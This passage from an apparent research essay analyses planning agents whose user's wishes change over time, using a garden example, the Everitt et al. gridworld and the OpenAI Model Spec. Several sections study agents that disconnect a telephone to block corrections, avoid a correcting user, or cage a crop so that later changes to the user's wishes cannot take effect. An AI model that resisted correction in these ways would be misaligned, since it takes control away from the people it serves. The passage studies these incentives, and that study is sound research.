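Everitt and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a gridworld, a small board of squares on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about. The reward at each time step depends on what lies in a goal area:

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the area})$$

Each weight is either $+1$ or $-1$. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. In the original, the user corrects the program only if the agent walks past, which gives the agent some control over the correction. We can put the change outside the agent's control by having the user make the correction at a fixed time, wherever the agent is.

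Until then the agent pushes rocks into the goal area. If it has moved two by the time the correction comes, they go from adding 2 to the reward at each step to subtracting 2, so the agent clears them out to make room for diamonds. It abandons its plan to leave them there, even though anyone who knew the user's schedule could have predicted the change. Everitt and colleagues call this self-contradictory behaviour time-inconsistent.

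In this story the user wanted diamonds from the start, so the first reward function was an error, and clearing out the rocks repairs the damage. Research on tampering usually studies cases like this, in which the intended reward function stays fixed while the implemented one changes. But when a person's wishes change, her earlier wishes were not a mistaken version of her later ones. The planning rule is the same, but the argument for obeying an update is weaker when the update doesn't correct an error.

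### One change of mind in the garden

In the original garden, this agent acts like the one that its developers retrained just before step 3. It digs up the vegetables when the woman's wish changes, which scores (2, 4) and earns 6 when each step is judged by the wish she holds at that step. At step 0, though, it planned to keep the vegetables to the end, so it counted on three more steps of vegetables than it would deliver.

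The error lowers the total reward by only 1 here. An agent that knew about the change could have planted flowers at step 2, so that they were ready at step 3, and earned 7 as judged by the wishes held at each step.

### A wish that alternates

Now suppose the woman wants vegetables at steps 0, 2 and 4 and flowers at steps 1, 3 and 5. The agent may know this pattern, but its planning rule doesn't use it.

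| Step | Wish | Bed before the step | Action | Planned reward by the current wish | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | vegetables | bare | plant vegetables | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | flowers | vegetables | plant flowers | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | vegetables | flowers | plant vegetables | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | flowers | vegetables | plant flowers | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | vegetables | flowers | plant vegetables | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | flowers | vegetables | none worth taking | 0 | 0 |

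Each planting would be the best choice if the current wish lasted, but the wish always changes by the next step. The agent keeps digging up the garden, and the woman never gets anything she wants, so the total reward measured by her wishes at each step is 0. An agent that planted flowers at step 0 and left them alone would have earned 6, since she wants flowers at three of the five steps when they are in bloom. Even leaving vegetables in throughout would have earned 2.

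No one can defend the result as better for a different self, either. The whole episode scores (1, 0) if the agent leaves the vegetables in at step 5 and (0, 0) if it digs them up. The agent could still have scored (2, 4) by planting vegetables at step 0 and changing to flowers at step 3, and all six selves prefer that plan to what the agent did.

The agent loses value because it ignores a change it could have predicted. At step 1, planting flowers seems to be worth 8 to the flower self, but it is actually worth 0 because the agent will dig them up at step 2. The flower self would have lost nothing if the agent had left the vegetables alone. The same thing could happen to Alice, who wants vegetables after a meal and burgers before one. If her assistant revises the week's grocery order every time her appetite changes, and each revision cancels a delivery that was about to leave, she gets neither.

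### How far ahead the agent looks

The digging has to stop when a six-step episode ends, but many real tasks have no fixed end. For these tasks, $H$ can't be the episode length, which is the number of steps after which the task is over. Carroll and colleagues distinguish this from a second meaning of $H$, the planning depth, which is the number of steps the agent looks ahead each time it plans, while the task itself goes on for longer.

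The two can produce different behaviour even when nobody's wishes change. In a version of an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is and earn 1 per step, or leave and earn 2 once and nothing afterwards. If the episode lasts ten steps, the agent should stay for nine and leave on the last. If the task never ends and the planning depth is ten, the agent always plans to stay for nine steps and then leave, but it makes a new plan at each step, so it stays forever. With a planning depth of 1, it leaves immediately.

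The garden agent has a planning depth of $d$ if the sum in its objective ends at step $k+d-1$ instead of $H-1$. Carroll and colleagues note that applying the initial reward in this way, with each new step as the starting point, is essentially identical to the TI-ignoring procedure. In an endless garden with an alternating wish, an agent with a planning depth of 2 or more replants at every step.

Planning further ahead can lead an agent into this trap. In a modified garden, each self gets 1 per step from its own crop and 0.6 from the other, and the wish alternates as before. When the woman's wish doesn't match the crop in the bed, an agent with depth 2 compares 1.2 for keeping the crop with 1 for replanting, so it keeps the crop. With depth 3 the comparison is 1.8 against 2, so the agent replants. It makes the same choice at every later step, and the woman gets nothing. With depth 2 she gets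 an average of 0.8 per step once the first crop is in.

The extra step of planning counts a benefit that the person gets only if the wish lasts, and it doesn't last. The agent can partly avoid this error by planning only about as far ahead as wishes usually persist, but it then undervalues actions whose benefits come later. With a planning depth of 2, it would never plant a tree that takes three steps to bear fruit, even for a person who has wanted fruit all her life.

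### When replanning costs little

If no action limits what the agent can do later, replanning loses no reward, as judged by the wishes held at each step. Suppose the gardener keeps her plants in pots, and the agent can immediately wheel either crop into view. Each step is then a separate choice, so choosing by the current wish is optimal. With the alternating wish, the agent earns 1 at three steps and 2 at the other three, for a total of 9. It still makes false assumptions about the future, but they don't affect what it does now.

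At the other extreme, the agent cannot undo its actions. In the last section's two-step example, the agent gains ε for the initial self while the later self loses $M$, which can be arbitrarily large. Replanning avoids that loss because the agent chooses at step 1, when it already uses the later self's reward function. But if the agent must choose at step 0 and the consequences arrive at step 1, it takes the same ε and the later self loses $M$ again. An agent without foresight can therefore also do unlimited harm through choices it makes before the person's wishes change.

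This can easily happen with Jerusalem artichokes, which no one can ever remove from the garden. If they are worth 1.1 per step to the vegetable self, the agent plants them at step 0 because it expects her to enjoy them for five steps. It earns 2.2 when each step is scored by the wishes she holds at that step, while ordinary vegetables followed by flowers would have earned 6. At least the agent doesn't choose artichokes *in order to* stop the flower self. If they were worth only 0.5 per step, an agent that expected its crop to be replaced might choose them for their permanence, but the naive agent expects no replacement and would plant ordinary vegetables.

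Most cases lie between these extremes: the agent can reverse its work, but at a price. The cost then depends on how often wishes change. With a single change at step 3 the agent falls 1 short of what it could have earned, and it would still fall only 1 short if the episode lasted a hundred steps. If the wish changes at regular intervals, the agent loses the first step of every interval to replanting. These are the long-run averages for an endless garden with the original rewards:

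| Steps between changes | Replanning, reward per step | Flowers throughout, reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1 |

Following the current wish is better than ignoring it and growing flowers when there are more than three steps between changes, and worse when there are fewer than three.

An agent can't be blamed for ignoring a change in wishes if it had no reason to expect any change, because a better planner with the same information would have made the same forecast. But it can be blamed if it knew that changes were likely, even if it couldn't predict each one. Suppose that a coin toss at every step decides which crop the woman wants. No one can predict the next toss, but everyone knows that today's wish has only an even chance of lasting until tomorrow. The naive agent finds the right crop in the bed half the time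 and replants the other half, so it averages 0.75 per step, while leaving flowers in averages 1. The naive agent needs the present wish to be a good forecast of later ones, and here it is a poor one.

Even a good forecast can be wrong, so the agent has reason to keep its options open. Everitt and colleagues point out that agents that learn what the person wants, and plan for several reward functions they may later have to serve, can be more careful about side effects. The TI-ignoring agent considers one reward function at a time, so it sees no value in leaving part of the bed free for something the woman doesn't want yet.

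### No motive to resist an update

Despite these losses, a designer might want an agent to ignore predictable changes, mainly because an agent that foresees an update may try to prevent it.

Under outside change, the agent can't affect what the woman wants, but it may be able to stop the news from reaching its program. Suppose that it can spend step 2 disconnecting the telephone on which she would send new instructions. The vegetables would survive that step without care but yield no reward during it, and the agent would then keep them to the end. An agent that correctly predicts its own behaviour expects that if it tends the vegetables now, it will earn 1 and then dig them up at step 3, when the new instructions arrive. If it disconnects the telephone, it expects to earn nothing now but 3 over the remaining steps, so disconnecting is better by the wishes it currently serves.

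The naive agent values tending the vegetables at 4, because it assumes that it will keep tending them whether or not the telephone rings. It values disconnecting the line at 3, so it leaves the telephone alone, and when the woman calls, it does as she asks. The agent stays open to correction because it assumes that today's wishes will last, which is also why it replants forever.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this under two conditions. The reward function must be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent may have an incentive to change it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward function must also be "state-based", meaning that it scores the state of the world and not which reward function the agent will have later. Parfit's Russian nobleman would violate this condition,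 since he cares about keeping his ideals as well as about who gets the land. When both conditions hold, the TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental reason to influence its future reward function.

The naive agent has no incentive to interfere with its reward function, but it also has none to protect it from accidental corruption, as a foresighted agent would. If the most convenient place to dump soil is on top of the telephone cable, the naive agent dumps it there. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

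### Assistants that follow the latest instruction

A chatbot that obeys the most recent instruction behaves somewhat like the naive agent. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has rules for which instructions take priority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, summarizes the order as the platform's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Within the same level, explicit instructions take priority over implicit ones, and after that, later ones over earlier ones.

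OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the account of which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts. But Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, so a later instruction probably still overrides an earlier one from the same person.

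Under that rule, Alice gets her fast food. Both of her instructions are explicit and come from the user, so the assistant follows the second, even though the first told it to ignore the second. A hint that she felt like a burger would not be enough, because her explicit request for healthy food would outrank it. She could bind herself more firmly by using a diet app whose developer has told the model to refuse fast-food orders, since the developer's instructions outrank hers. The new guidance on memory also favors the current request. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should use what it knows of a user's history but not let that override the details of a request.

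The Spec also requires the openness to correction that makes the naive planner attractive. Mowshowitz reports that the model must actively support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down. The naive planner accepts correction because of how it calculates the value of its actions, whereas OpenAI has to train its models toward the behavior the Spec describes. OpenAI concedes, in a line quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

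The naive planner ignores how wishes may change, but the Spec tells the model to consider how users might see things on reflection, as with someone who may regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The passage is about second thoughts, not changing tastes, but the same principle would seem to stop an assistant from planting flowers at step 2 just because it expects the woman to want them at step 3. It could still tell her what it expects. In the alternating garden, it could point out at step 1 that she will want vegetables again tomorrow, and that flowers planted today will be gone before she can enjoy them. She might then tell it to stop digging, an instruction the formal agent has no way to ask for.

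## Current reward with foresight: planning around one's own later changes of mind

An agent can follow the person's current wishes without assuming that they will last. It chooses today's action to serve today's wish, taking into account that it expects to serve a different one tomorrow. Economists studied this kind of planning long before anyone applied it to machines, because people often know they won't stick to their plans.

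### Three ways to handle a plan that will not last

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period of time. At each date τ she values a whole plan of consumption $C$ by

$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T\lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

Here $u$ is the value of what she consumes at date $t$, and λ is a discount that depends on how far away that date is. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne on 26 September, which may matter more as the day gets closer, or equally all year because the day is a birthday. Only the discount changes as time passes, but that change can make her abandon a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

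A naive person keeps making new plans and dropping them. Someone who foresees this can precommit, either by removing her later options or by attaching a penalty to them. Strotz, for example, chose to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. If she can't bind herself, she can use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means ruling out any plan she would later abandon and looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

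*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example where the results differ. An agent can stop immediately or go on, and if it goes on, it must choose again at the second step. The agent's first self weights the rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. Its second self weights the two remaining rewards by 3 and 1.

| Route | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
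|---|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | (no choice to make) |
| Go on, then take the early reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it expects 9, but its second self takes the early reward and the first self gets 5. An agent that could precommit would get the 9. A consistent planner can't precommit, but it foresees what its second self would do, so it stops immediately and gets 8.

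Strotz also gave a formula for the consistent plan: the person should act as if she discounted at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which her true discount is falling at the present moment. But his derivation fixed the total that each self consumes in its own short interval, so no self could decide to save more for the next. He left open the case where a person chooses one period's consumption at a time. The economist Robert Pollak corrected the analysis in 1968.

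A small example shows why the formula fails for separate choices. Suppose a woman has 42 coins to spend over three weeks and values each week's spending by its logarithm. Each of her selves counts its own week fully and every later week at half. Strotz's formula, applied week by week, has her halve her spending each week, from 24 coins to 12 to 6. But in the second week she will spend two thirds of whatever is left, because she then counts the last week at half. Knowing this, her first self does better to spend 21 coins and leave 21, which she will later split into 14 and 7. A consistent planner therefore has to work out how her later selves will respond to each amount she might leave them.

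### A game between successive selves

Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari made this dependence explicit in 1973. According to Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005), Peleg and Yaari treated each decision period as a separate player and looked for an equilibrium of the resulting game.

The same can be done with a DR-MDP. There is one player for each step, and the player at step $k$ chooses only the action at that step but cares about the rest of the episode as judged by $R_{\theta_k}$. Let μ be the rule that gives every self's action, and let $W^{\theta}_{t}(s_t,\theta_t)$ be the total that the reward function $R_\theta$ assigns, on average, to steps $t$ to $H-1$ when all the selves from $t$ onwards follow μ. Each self then chooses

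$$\mu_k(s_k,\theta_k)\in\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_k}(s_k,a,s_{k+1})+W^{\theta_k}_{k+1}(s_{k+1},\theta_{k+1})\right]$$

Of the two reward parameters in $W$, the superscript $\theta_k$ represents the wishes used to evaluate the future, and $\theta_{k+1}$ represents the wishes that will determine the next action. A naive planner uses $\theta_k$ for both.

A rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it satisfies this condition at every step and in every situation, including situations that never arise if everyone follows the rule. Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition, which requires only that no player could gain by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs.

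The difference between Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria matters even when the selves want the same thing. Suppose the selves at steps 3 and 4 both want flowers, and changing the crop in the garden takes two steps, one to clear the bed and one to plant it. The self at step 3 leaves the vegetables alone because the self at step 4 would not plant a cleared bed. The self at step 4 has no reason to change that rule because the bed never gets cleared. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it gives them no reward. It is not subgame-perfect, because a self who did face a cleared bed at step 4 would plant flowers and enjoy them at step 5.

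Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler (1992), in *Credible Equilibria in Games with Utilities Changing during the Play*, make a related objection to Peleg and Yaari's use of Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no single self can gain by changing the plan, but several selves might gain by changing it together, and one person's selves can cooperate easily because they are the same individual. Ferreira and colleagues instead look for plans where no group of one player's selves could gain from a change they would actually carry out.

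### Solving the garden backwards

We can find a subgame-perfect plan by backward induction, as in an ordinary MDP, but we have to keep a separate running total for each reward function. Suppose the bed in the original garden already holds vegetables. The last column gives the total reward from that step to the end, as counted by the vegetable self and by the flower self.

| Step | Who chooses | Best action | Still to come |
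|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | flower self | leave the vegetables (too late to replant) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | flower self | plant flowers | (0, 2) |
| 3 | flower self | plant flowers | (0, 4) |
| 2 | vegetable self | keep vegetables | (1, 4) |
| 1 | vegetable self | keep vegetables | (2, 4) |

At step 0 the bed is bare, and the agent plants vegetables. The plan scores (2, 4), the same as the naive agent's. The agents differ only in what they expect at step 0. The naive agent expects the vegetable self to get 5, while the foresighted agent correctly expects 2.

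This agent could have planted flowers at step 2, so that they were ready when the woman wanted them. It knows that she will want them, but foresight doesn't make it give weight to her later wishes. At step 2 it optimizes only her current wish for vegetables, and planting flowers would lose a step of vegetables without gaining anything by that wish.

Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with a young person who can spend money on holidays now or save it. She values holidays now at 10. She values travelling in old age at 20, but her older self will spend the savings on a home for the aged, which the young self values at 5 and the old self values at 100. She therefore takes the holidays, since 10 is more than 5. Ferreira and colleagues report that people often tell them she should save because 100 is so large. They answer that if she cared about her older self, her own values would already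 reflect that.

### When the outcome depends on a tie

Foresight helps more in the garden where the woman wants vegetables at steps 0, 2 and 4 and flowers at steps 1, 3 and 5. The naive agent digs up the bed almost every step and earns nothing. Suppose the foresighted agent leaves the bed alone whenever the self it serves is indifferent. At step 5 it is too late to plant flowers, so vegetables planted at step 4 will survive to the end, and the self at step 4 would replace any flowers it found. The self at step 3 foresees this and keeps the vegetables, since any flowers it planted would be gone a step later. The same reasoning applies at step 1, so the agent grows vegetables throughout. The plan scores (5, 0) and earns 2 by the wishes held at each step.

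Now suppose the only change is that the flower self digs up the vegetables at step 5, when it gets nothing whether they stay or go. Vegetables planted at step 4 are then worthless to the self who plants them, and any flowers already in the bed stay there. This makes it worth planting flowers at step 3, and so also at step 1. The vegetable self at step 0 gets nothing whatever it plants, so it may as well plant flowers. The result is flowers throughout, which scores (0, 10).

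Both plans are subgame-perfect. Which one the agent follows depends on how it settles a choice at step 5 that makes no difference to the self making it. (If planting takes even a little effort, the flower self leaves the vegetables alone and only the first plan remains.)

Lattimore and Hutter found the same problem with an agent that counts only the present reward and the next one. At each step it can stop and collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one: $1/2$ at the first step, $2/3$ at the second, $3/4$ at the third, and so on. A naive agent waits forever. There are two subgame-perfect policies, one that stops at every odd step and one at every even step. If the first self expects the next one to stop, it waits and collects $2/3$ a step later. If it expects the next self to wait, it takes $1/2$ now. Lattimore and Hutter say that few people have studied how players might settle on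 one such policy, and think this is another reason to avoid time-inconsistent agents.

### When no consistent plan exists

A garden with finitely many steps, states and actions always has a subgame-perfect plan, because each self chooses from a finite list of actions. Such a plan may not exist when a self can choose any amount in a continuous range. Gul and Pesendorfer give a four-period example, based on one by Peleg and Yaari, in which each self gives full weight to consumption in its own period and half weight to consumption in every later period.

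- The period-1 self chooses a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes $1-\gamma$.
- The period-2 self can consume 0.4, which guarantees 1 in each of the last two periods. It can also consume 1, which leaves the period-3 self with a choice.
- That choice is between consuming γ immediately and nothing in period 4, or nothing immediately and 1 in period 4.

The period-3 self takes γ if γ is above 0.5 and waits if γ is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, and under Gul and Pesendorfer's definition it does what the previous self would prefer, which is to wait. A period-2 self that expects this values consuming 1 at 1.5 and consuming 0.4 at 1.4, so it consumes 1. But if γ is slightly above 0.5, the period-3 self won't wait, so consuming 1 is worth only about 1.25 to the period-2 self, which consumes 0.4 instead.

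The period-1 self wants the period-2 self to consume 0.4, because it values the whole plan at $2.2-\gamma$ if that happens and at $2-\gamma$ if it doesn't. It therefore wants γ to be above 0.5 but as close to 0.5 as possible. There is no smallest number above 0.5, so whatever it chooses, it could have done slightly better.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that such failures are common in problems with more than three periods when the selves disagree even about small differences in consumption. Peleg and Yaari proposed letting each self's choice depend on the options that earlier selves faced, and not only on what they consumed. This ensures that a solution exists, but Gul and Pesendorfer point out that it often makes behaviour change abruptly when the problem changes only slightly. A program can avoid the failures more easily by rounding the amounts to a finite list. Backward induction then always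 finds a plan, though a finer list may give a different one.

### From discount rates to reward functions

In Strotz's model, the selves never disagree if the discount has the form $\lambda(t)=k^t$, which means that each further unit of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Lattimore and Hutter generalize this to agents whose discounting changes as they get older. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the self at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

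$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all }t\ge k$$

Later selves may scale all the remaining weights up or down, but they must keep the ratios between them the same. An agent that cares equally about every step until a fixed date meets this condition. An agent that always cares equally about the next ten steps and not at all about later ones fails it, because step 11 has no weight at step 1 but as much as any other step in the window at step 2.

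Discounting is the special case of a DR-MDP that economists have studied most. Every self values the same events but gives different weights to the times when they happen. According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for example by repeatedly putting off a task. The gardener example is different because the selves disagree about what should grow in the bed rather than when.

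Later selves will still keep to the first self's plan if each one's reward function is a positive multiple of the first self's on all the remaining transitions, because they then all rank the remaining plans the same way. But discounting at a constant rate is no longer enough to guarantee this. If both of the gardener's selves discount by ten per cent per step, one still wants vegetables to the end and the other still wants flowers. Strotz warned that consistent planning becomes "more involved" when more than the discount changes over time.

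Lattimore and Hutter's condition also requires agreement in every possible environment, which is more than any single task needs. For example, if planting flowers took three steps, the flower self could not have any before the episode ended, so it would have no reason to dig up the vegetables. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls a person's plans "effectively consistent" if she doesn't revise them over time. It notes that such consistency can reduce her exposure to Dutch books, which are sets of deals that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

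The existence result carries over more easily. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one subgame-perfect policy exists for any pattern of discounting, even if the task never ends. They assume that the agent has finitely many actions and observations, that rewards are bounded, and that rewards in the distant future contribute less and less to the total. They cut the task off after longer and longer periods, solve each shortened task by backward induction, and show that some of these solutions converge to a policy for the endless task. With a finite episode and finitely many states, actions and reward parameters, backward induction alone is enough, whether the selves differ in patience or in taste. Every DR-MDP of this kind therefore has a subgame-perfect plan, and it may have several, as in the alternating garden.

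### Learning a plan that later selves will follow

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that one reward function applies to the whole episode. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) instead lets the reward for an event depend on the time and state from which someone evaluates it. If the state includes θ, the model covers a person whose wishes change.

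Their method has to correct Bellman's recursion. Normally an agent values an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of the next state. But if the next self has a different reward function, its valuation is of no direct use to the present self. Lesmana and Pun add a correction for the difference. In DR-MDP terms, and writing $Q_k$ for the value to the self at step $k$ of an action followed by the later selves' policy, the recursion is

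$$Q_k=\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_k}(s_k,a_k,s_{k+1})+Q_{k+1}-\sum_{t=k+1}^{H-1}\big(R_{\theta_{k+1}}-R_{\theta_k}\big)(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

For example, suppose the agent in the original garden keeps vegetables at step 2. The immediate reward is 1, and the next self values what follows at 4. The vegetable self values the same events at 0, so the correction subtracts the difference of 4, leaving a total of 1.

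Policy iteration also has to change. The standard version evaluates a policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats. In an ordinary MDP these switches never make the policy worse, but that guarantee fails when the criterion for judging a policy differs from step to step. Lesmana and Pun's "backward policy iteration" therefore starts at the last step and works back to the first. At each step it evaluates the possible actions assuming that the policy it has just updated will be followed at later steps, and it changes an action only if another is strictly better. They prove that with finitely many states and actions, the procedure terminates at a subgame-perfect policy. If it always switches to the best action available, it needs only one backward sweep.

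A sweep over every state is too slow for large problems, so they also derive two algorithms that learn from simulated experience and test them on an investment problem. Because the procedure keeps the old action when there is a tie, the starting policy can determine which equilibrium it reaches. In the alternating garden, a starting policy that digs up vegetables at step 5 could lead to flowers throughout, while one that leaves them alone leads to vegetables.

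Lesmana and Pun argue that consistent plans suit a learning agent that acts on a person's behalf, since such an agent should keep its plan open to re-evaluation. A plan fixed at the start can become poor as the world departs from what the agent expected, especially over a long period. This is a good reason to want a plan that survives re-evaluation, but the agent may achieve that by ensuring that nobody can change the plan later.

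### Binding the later self

Everitt and colleagues call this planner a "TI-considering" agent. They represent each action as the choice of a separate agent with its own reward function, and trace how one agent can influence the next. If the first agent can change the next agent's reward function, it can use that influence to control the next action. In their gridworld, the TI-considering agent avoids the user who would correct it and keeps collecting rocks.

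They show that, under certain conditions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its future reward function is to preserve it. This result requires the two conditions from their result about the naive agent and a third, that the reward function carries no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise the agent might alter the reward function to see how the user reacts.

When the person's own reward function changes through causes outside the agent's control, this kind of preservation is impossible because nothing the agent does affects θ. But the agent can still influence its later actions through the physical state, which determines what those actions can achieve.

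Suppose the garden agent can also bolt a steel cage over the bed. This takes a whole step, yields no reward during that step, and fixes the crop for good. Caged vegetables still yield 1 per step to the vegetable self. At step 2, the agent foresees that it will replace uncaged vegetables at step 3, so keeping them without a cage would give the vegetable self only 1. Fitting the cage gives 0 at step 2 and a total of 3 over the last three steps, so the agent fits it. Fitting it at step 1 would have worked equally well. Over the whole episode, the vegetable self gets 4 instead of 2.

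| Agent | Cage | Score | Total by the wishes held at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | no | (5, 0) | 2 |
| Current reward, naive | no | (2, 4) | 6 |
| Current reward, foresighted | yes | (4, 0) | 1 |

The foresighted agent scores lowest when each step is judged by the wishes the person holds at that step. Its plan also serves the person's initial wish for vegetables worse than growing vegetables throughout would, and serves the later wish for flowers no better. Only the foresighted agent spends a step on a cage, to protect the bed from its own later actions. The agent that optimizes the initial reward doesn't need one, because it can rely on itself to keep growing vegetables. The naive agent sees no use for one, because it expects to keep growing them too.

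The cage can be less attractive when the change is uncertain. Suppose the woman comes to want flowers at step 3 with probability $p$ and otherwise never does. At step 2, the cage is worth 3 to the vegetable self and going without is worth $1+3(1-p)$, so the agent fits the cage if $p$ is above one third. Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. This agent holds back only because fitting the cage means a step without vegetables, and it gives no value to the flowers the woman might want.

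A longer episode can make both selves much worse off. Suppose the episode lasts a hundred steps and there is no cage, but the agent can plant Jerusalem artichokes, which no one can ever remove. The vegetable self values them at only 0.02 per step, and the flower self does not want them at all. If the agent keeps ordinary vegetables until the change, the vegetable self gets 2. If it plants artichokes at step 2 instead, the vegetable self gets 1 from the vegetables at step 1 and 1.94 from 97 steps of artichokes, so the agent plants them. This plan scores (2.94, 0), while growing vegetables until step 49 and then changing to flowers would have scored (49, 98).

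Both selves would prefer that compromise by a wide margin, but this agent can't rely on its later self to honour it. At step 3, replanting immediately is worth 192 to the flower self, and waiting until step 50 is worth only 98. Planning by backward induction therefore rules out the compromise. Polemarchakis (2021), in *Liberal parentalism*, proves a general result of this kind, in a model where present well-being may also depend on remembered experience. Even when a child correctly anticipates how his own preferences will change, in all but exceptional cases a parent could make Pareto-improving interventions, which help some of the child's selves without harming any.

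A person may be unable to avoid this difficulty, because she can't control what she will do next year, but for an agent it comes from the design. The same program runs at step 3 as at step 0, so its designers could have it carry out the compromise. They make it play a game against itself when they let each new wish determine what it pursues from then on and also let it plan around those changes in advance.

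Binding the later self isn't always a mistake, and Alice might well want her assistant to lock the fast food away. Gul and Pesendorfer show how hard it is to tell from a person's choices alone whether binding her later self benefits her. Suppose someone puts her savings where she can't reach them, although she would spend them if she could. On the usual reading, this helps her earlier self and harms her later one. But the same behaviour fits a person whose preferences never change, and for whom resisting the temptation to spend takes more effort than it is worth when the money is available. On that reading, every self is better off with the savings locked away. This defence doesn't apply to the cage in the garden, because by stipulation the flower self really wants flowers and the cage gives her nothing.

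Strotz suggested generally letting people bind themselves if the commitment didn't begin for a couple of years, because a person can judge fairly between two distant dates when no immediate pleasure is at stake. This rule works for impatience, which mainly distorts choices between now and later. It would not protect the flower self, because the vegetable self wants vegetables at every step and would still cage the bed if the change of wishes were ten years away.

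## Real-time reward: judging each moment by the wishes held at that moment

The foresighted agent cages the vegetables because the vegetable self cares about steps 3, 4 and 5, when the woman will want something else. Real-time reward leaves that concern out. Each self judges only the steps at which the person is that self, and the agent maximizes the sum:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

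Real-time reward scores each step with the reward function the person has at that step, so the two share a subscript. The intuition, according to Carroll and colleagues, is that the self who experiences a moment should be the one to evaluate it. If Alice eats a meal on day thirty, its score depends on what she thinks of it that day, and what she thought of it on day one has no effect.

The totals "by the wishes held at each step", used so far to compare plans, are values of this sum. By definition, an agent that maximizes the sum scores at least as high on that measure as any other agent, so its high score is no reason to accept the measure.

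### Planning with the wish as part of the state

Each term in the sum depends only on the world state, the current wish and the action. The agent can therefore treat the pair $(s,\theta)$ as the state of an ordinary MDP and use Bellman's method, starting from $V_H=0$:

$$V_t(s,\theta)=\max_a\sum_{s',\theta'}T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)\left[R_\theta(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s',\theta')\right]$$

The current wish scores the current step, and $V_{t+1}(s',\theta')$ scores later steps by the wishes the person will hold then. The foresighted planner needed a separate running total for each reward function, because its selves valued the same future differently. Here a single total is enough. If the agent stops halfway and recalculates, it gets the same values as before, so it has no reason to abandon its plan and no use for a cage. (An agent that had to learn the person's wishes as it went would fall short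 of this optimum by some amount, its regret.)

In the original garden, the calculation gives these values for each step after the first:

| Step | Wish | Most still to come, vegetables in the bed | Most still to come, flowers in the bed | Best action with vegetables in the bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | flowers | 0 | 2 | none worth taking |
| 4 | flowers | 2 | 4 | plant flowers |
| 3 | flowers | 4 | 6 | plant flowers |
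| 2 | vegetables | 6 | 6 | plant flowers |
| 1 | vegetables | 7 | 6 | keep vegetables |

At step 0 the agent plants vegetables. It keeps them for one step, then replaces them with flowers at step 2 so that the flowers are ready when the woman starts to want them. The plan scores (1, 6). Judged by the wishes held at each step, it earns 1 + 6 = 7, the maximum. Waiting until step 3 to switch to flowers would have earned 6.

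At step 2, though, the woman still wants vegetables when the agent digs them up. That step scores 0 by her current wish, and the agent accepts this because the planting will lead to higher scores later. An agent that maximizes real-time reward can therefore act against what the person wants now, even though each step is scored only by the wishes held at that step.

The agent also needs to forecast the woman's wishes. Suppose she comes to want flowers at step 3 with probability $p$ and otherwise never does. If the agent keeps the vegetables at step 2 and waits to see what she wants, its expected reward from then on is $1+4p+3(1-p)=4+p$. If it plants flowers at step 2, its expected reward is $6p+2(1-p)=2+4p$, because it has to change the bed back if she still wants vegetables. Planting early is better only if $p$ is above two thirds.

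Forecasting helps most in the garden where the person's wish alternates at every step. There, the real-time agent plants flowers once and gets a reward of 6, while the naive planner gets 0.

### Putting θ in the state does not settle the matter

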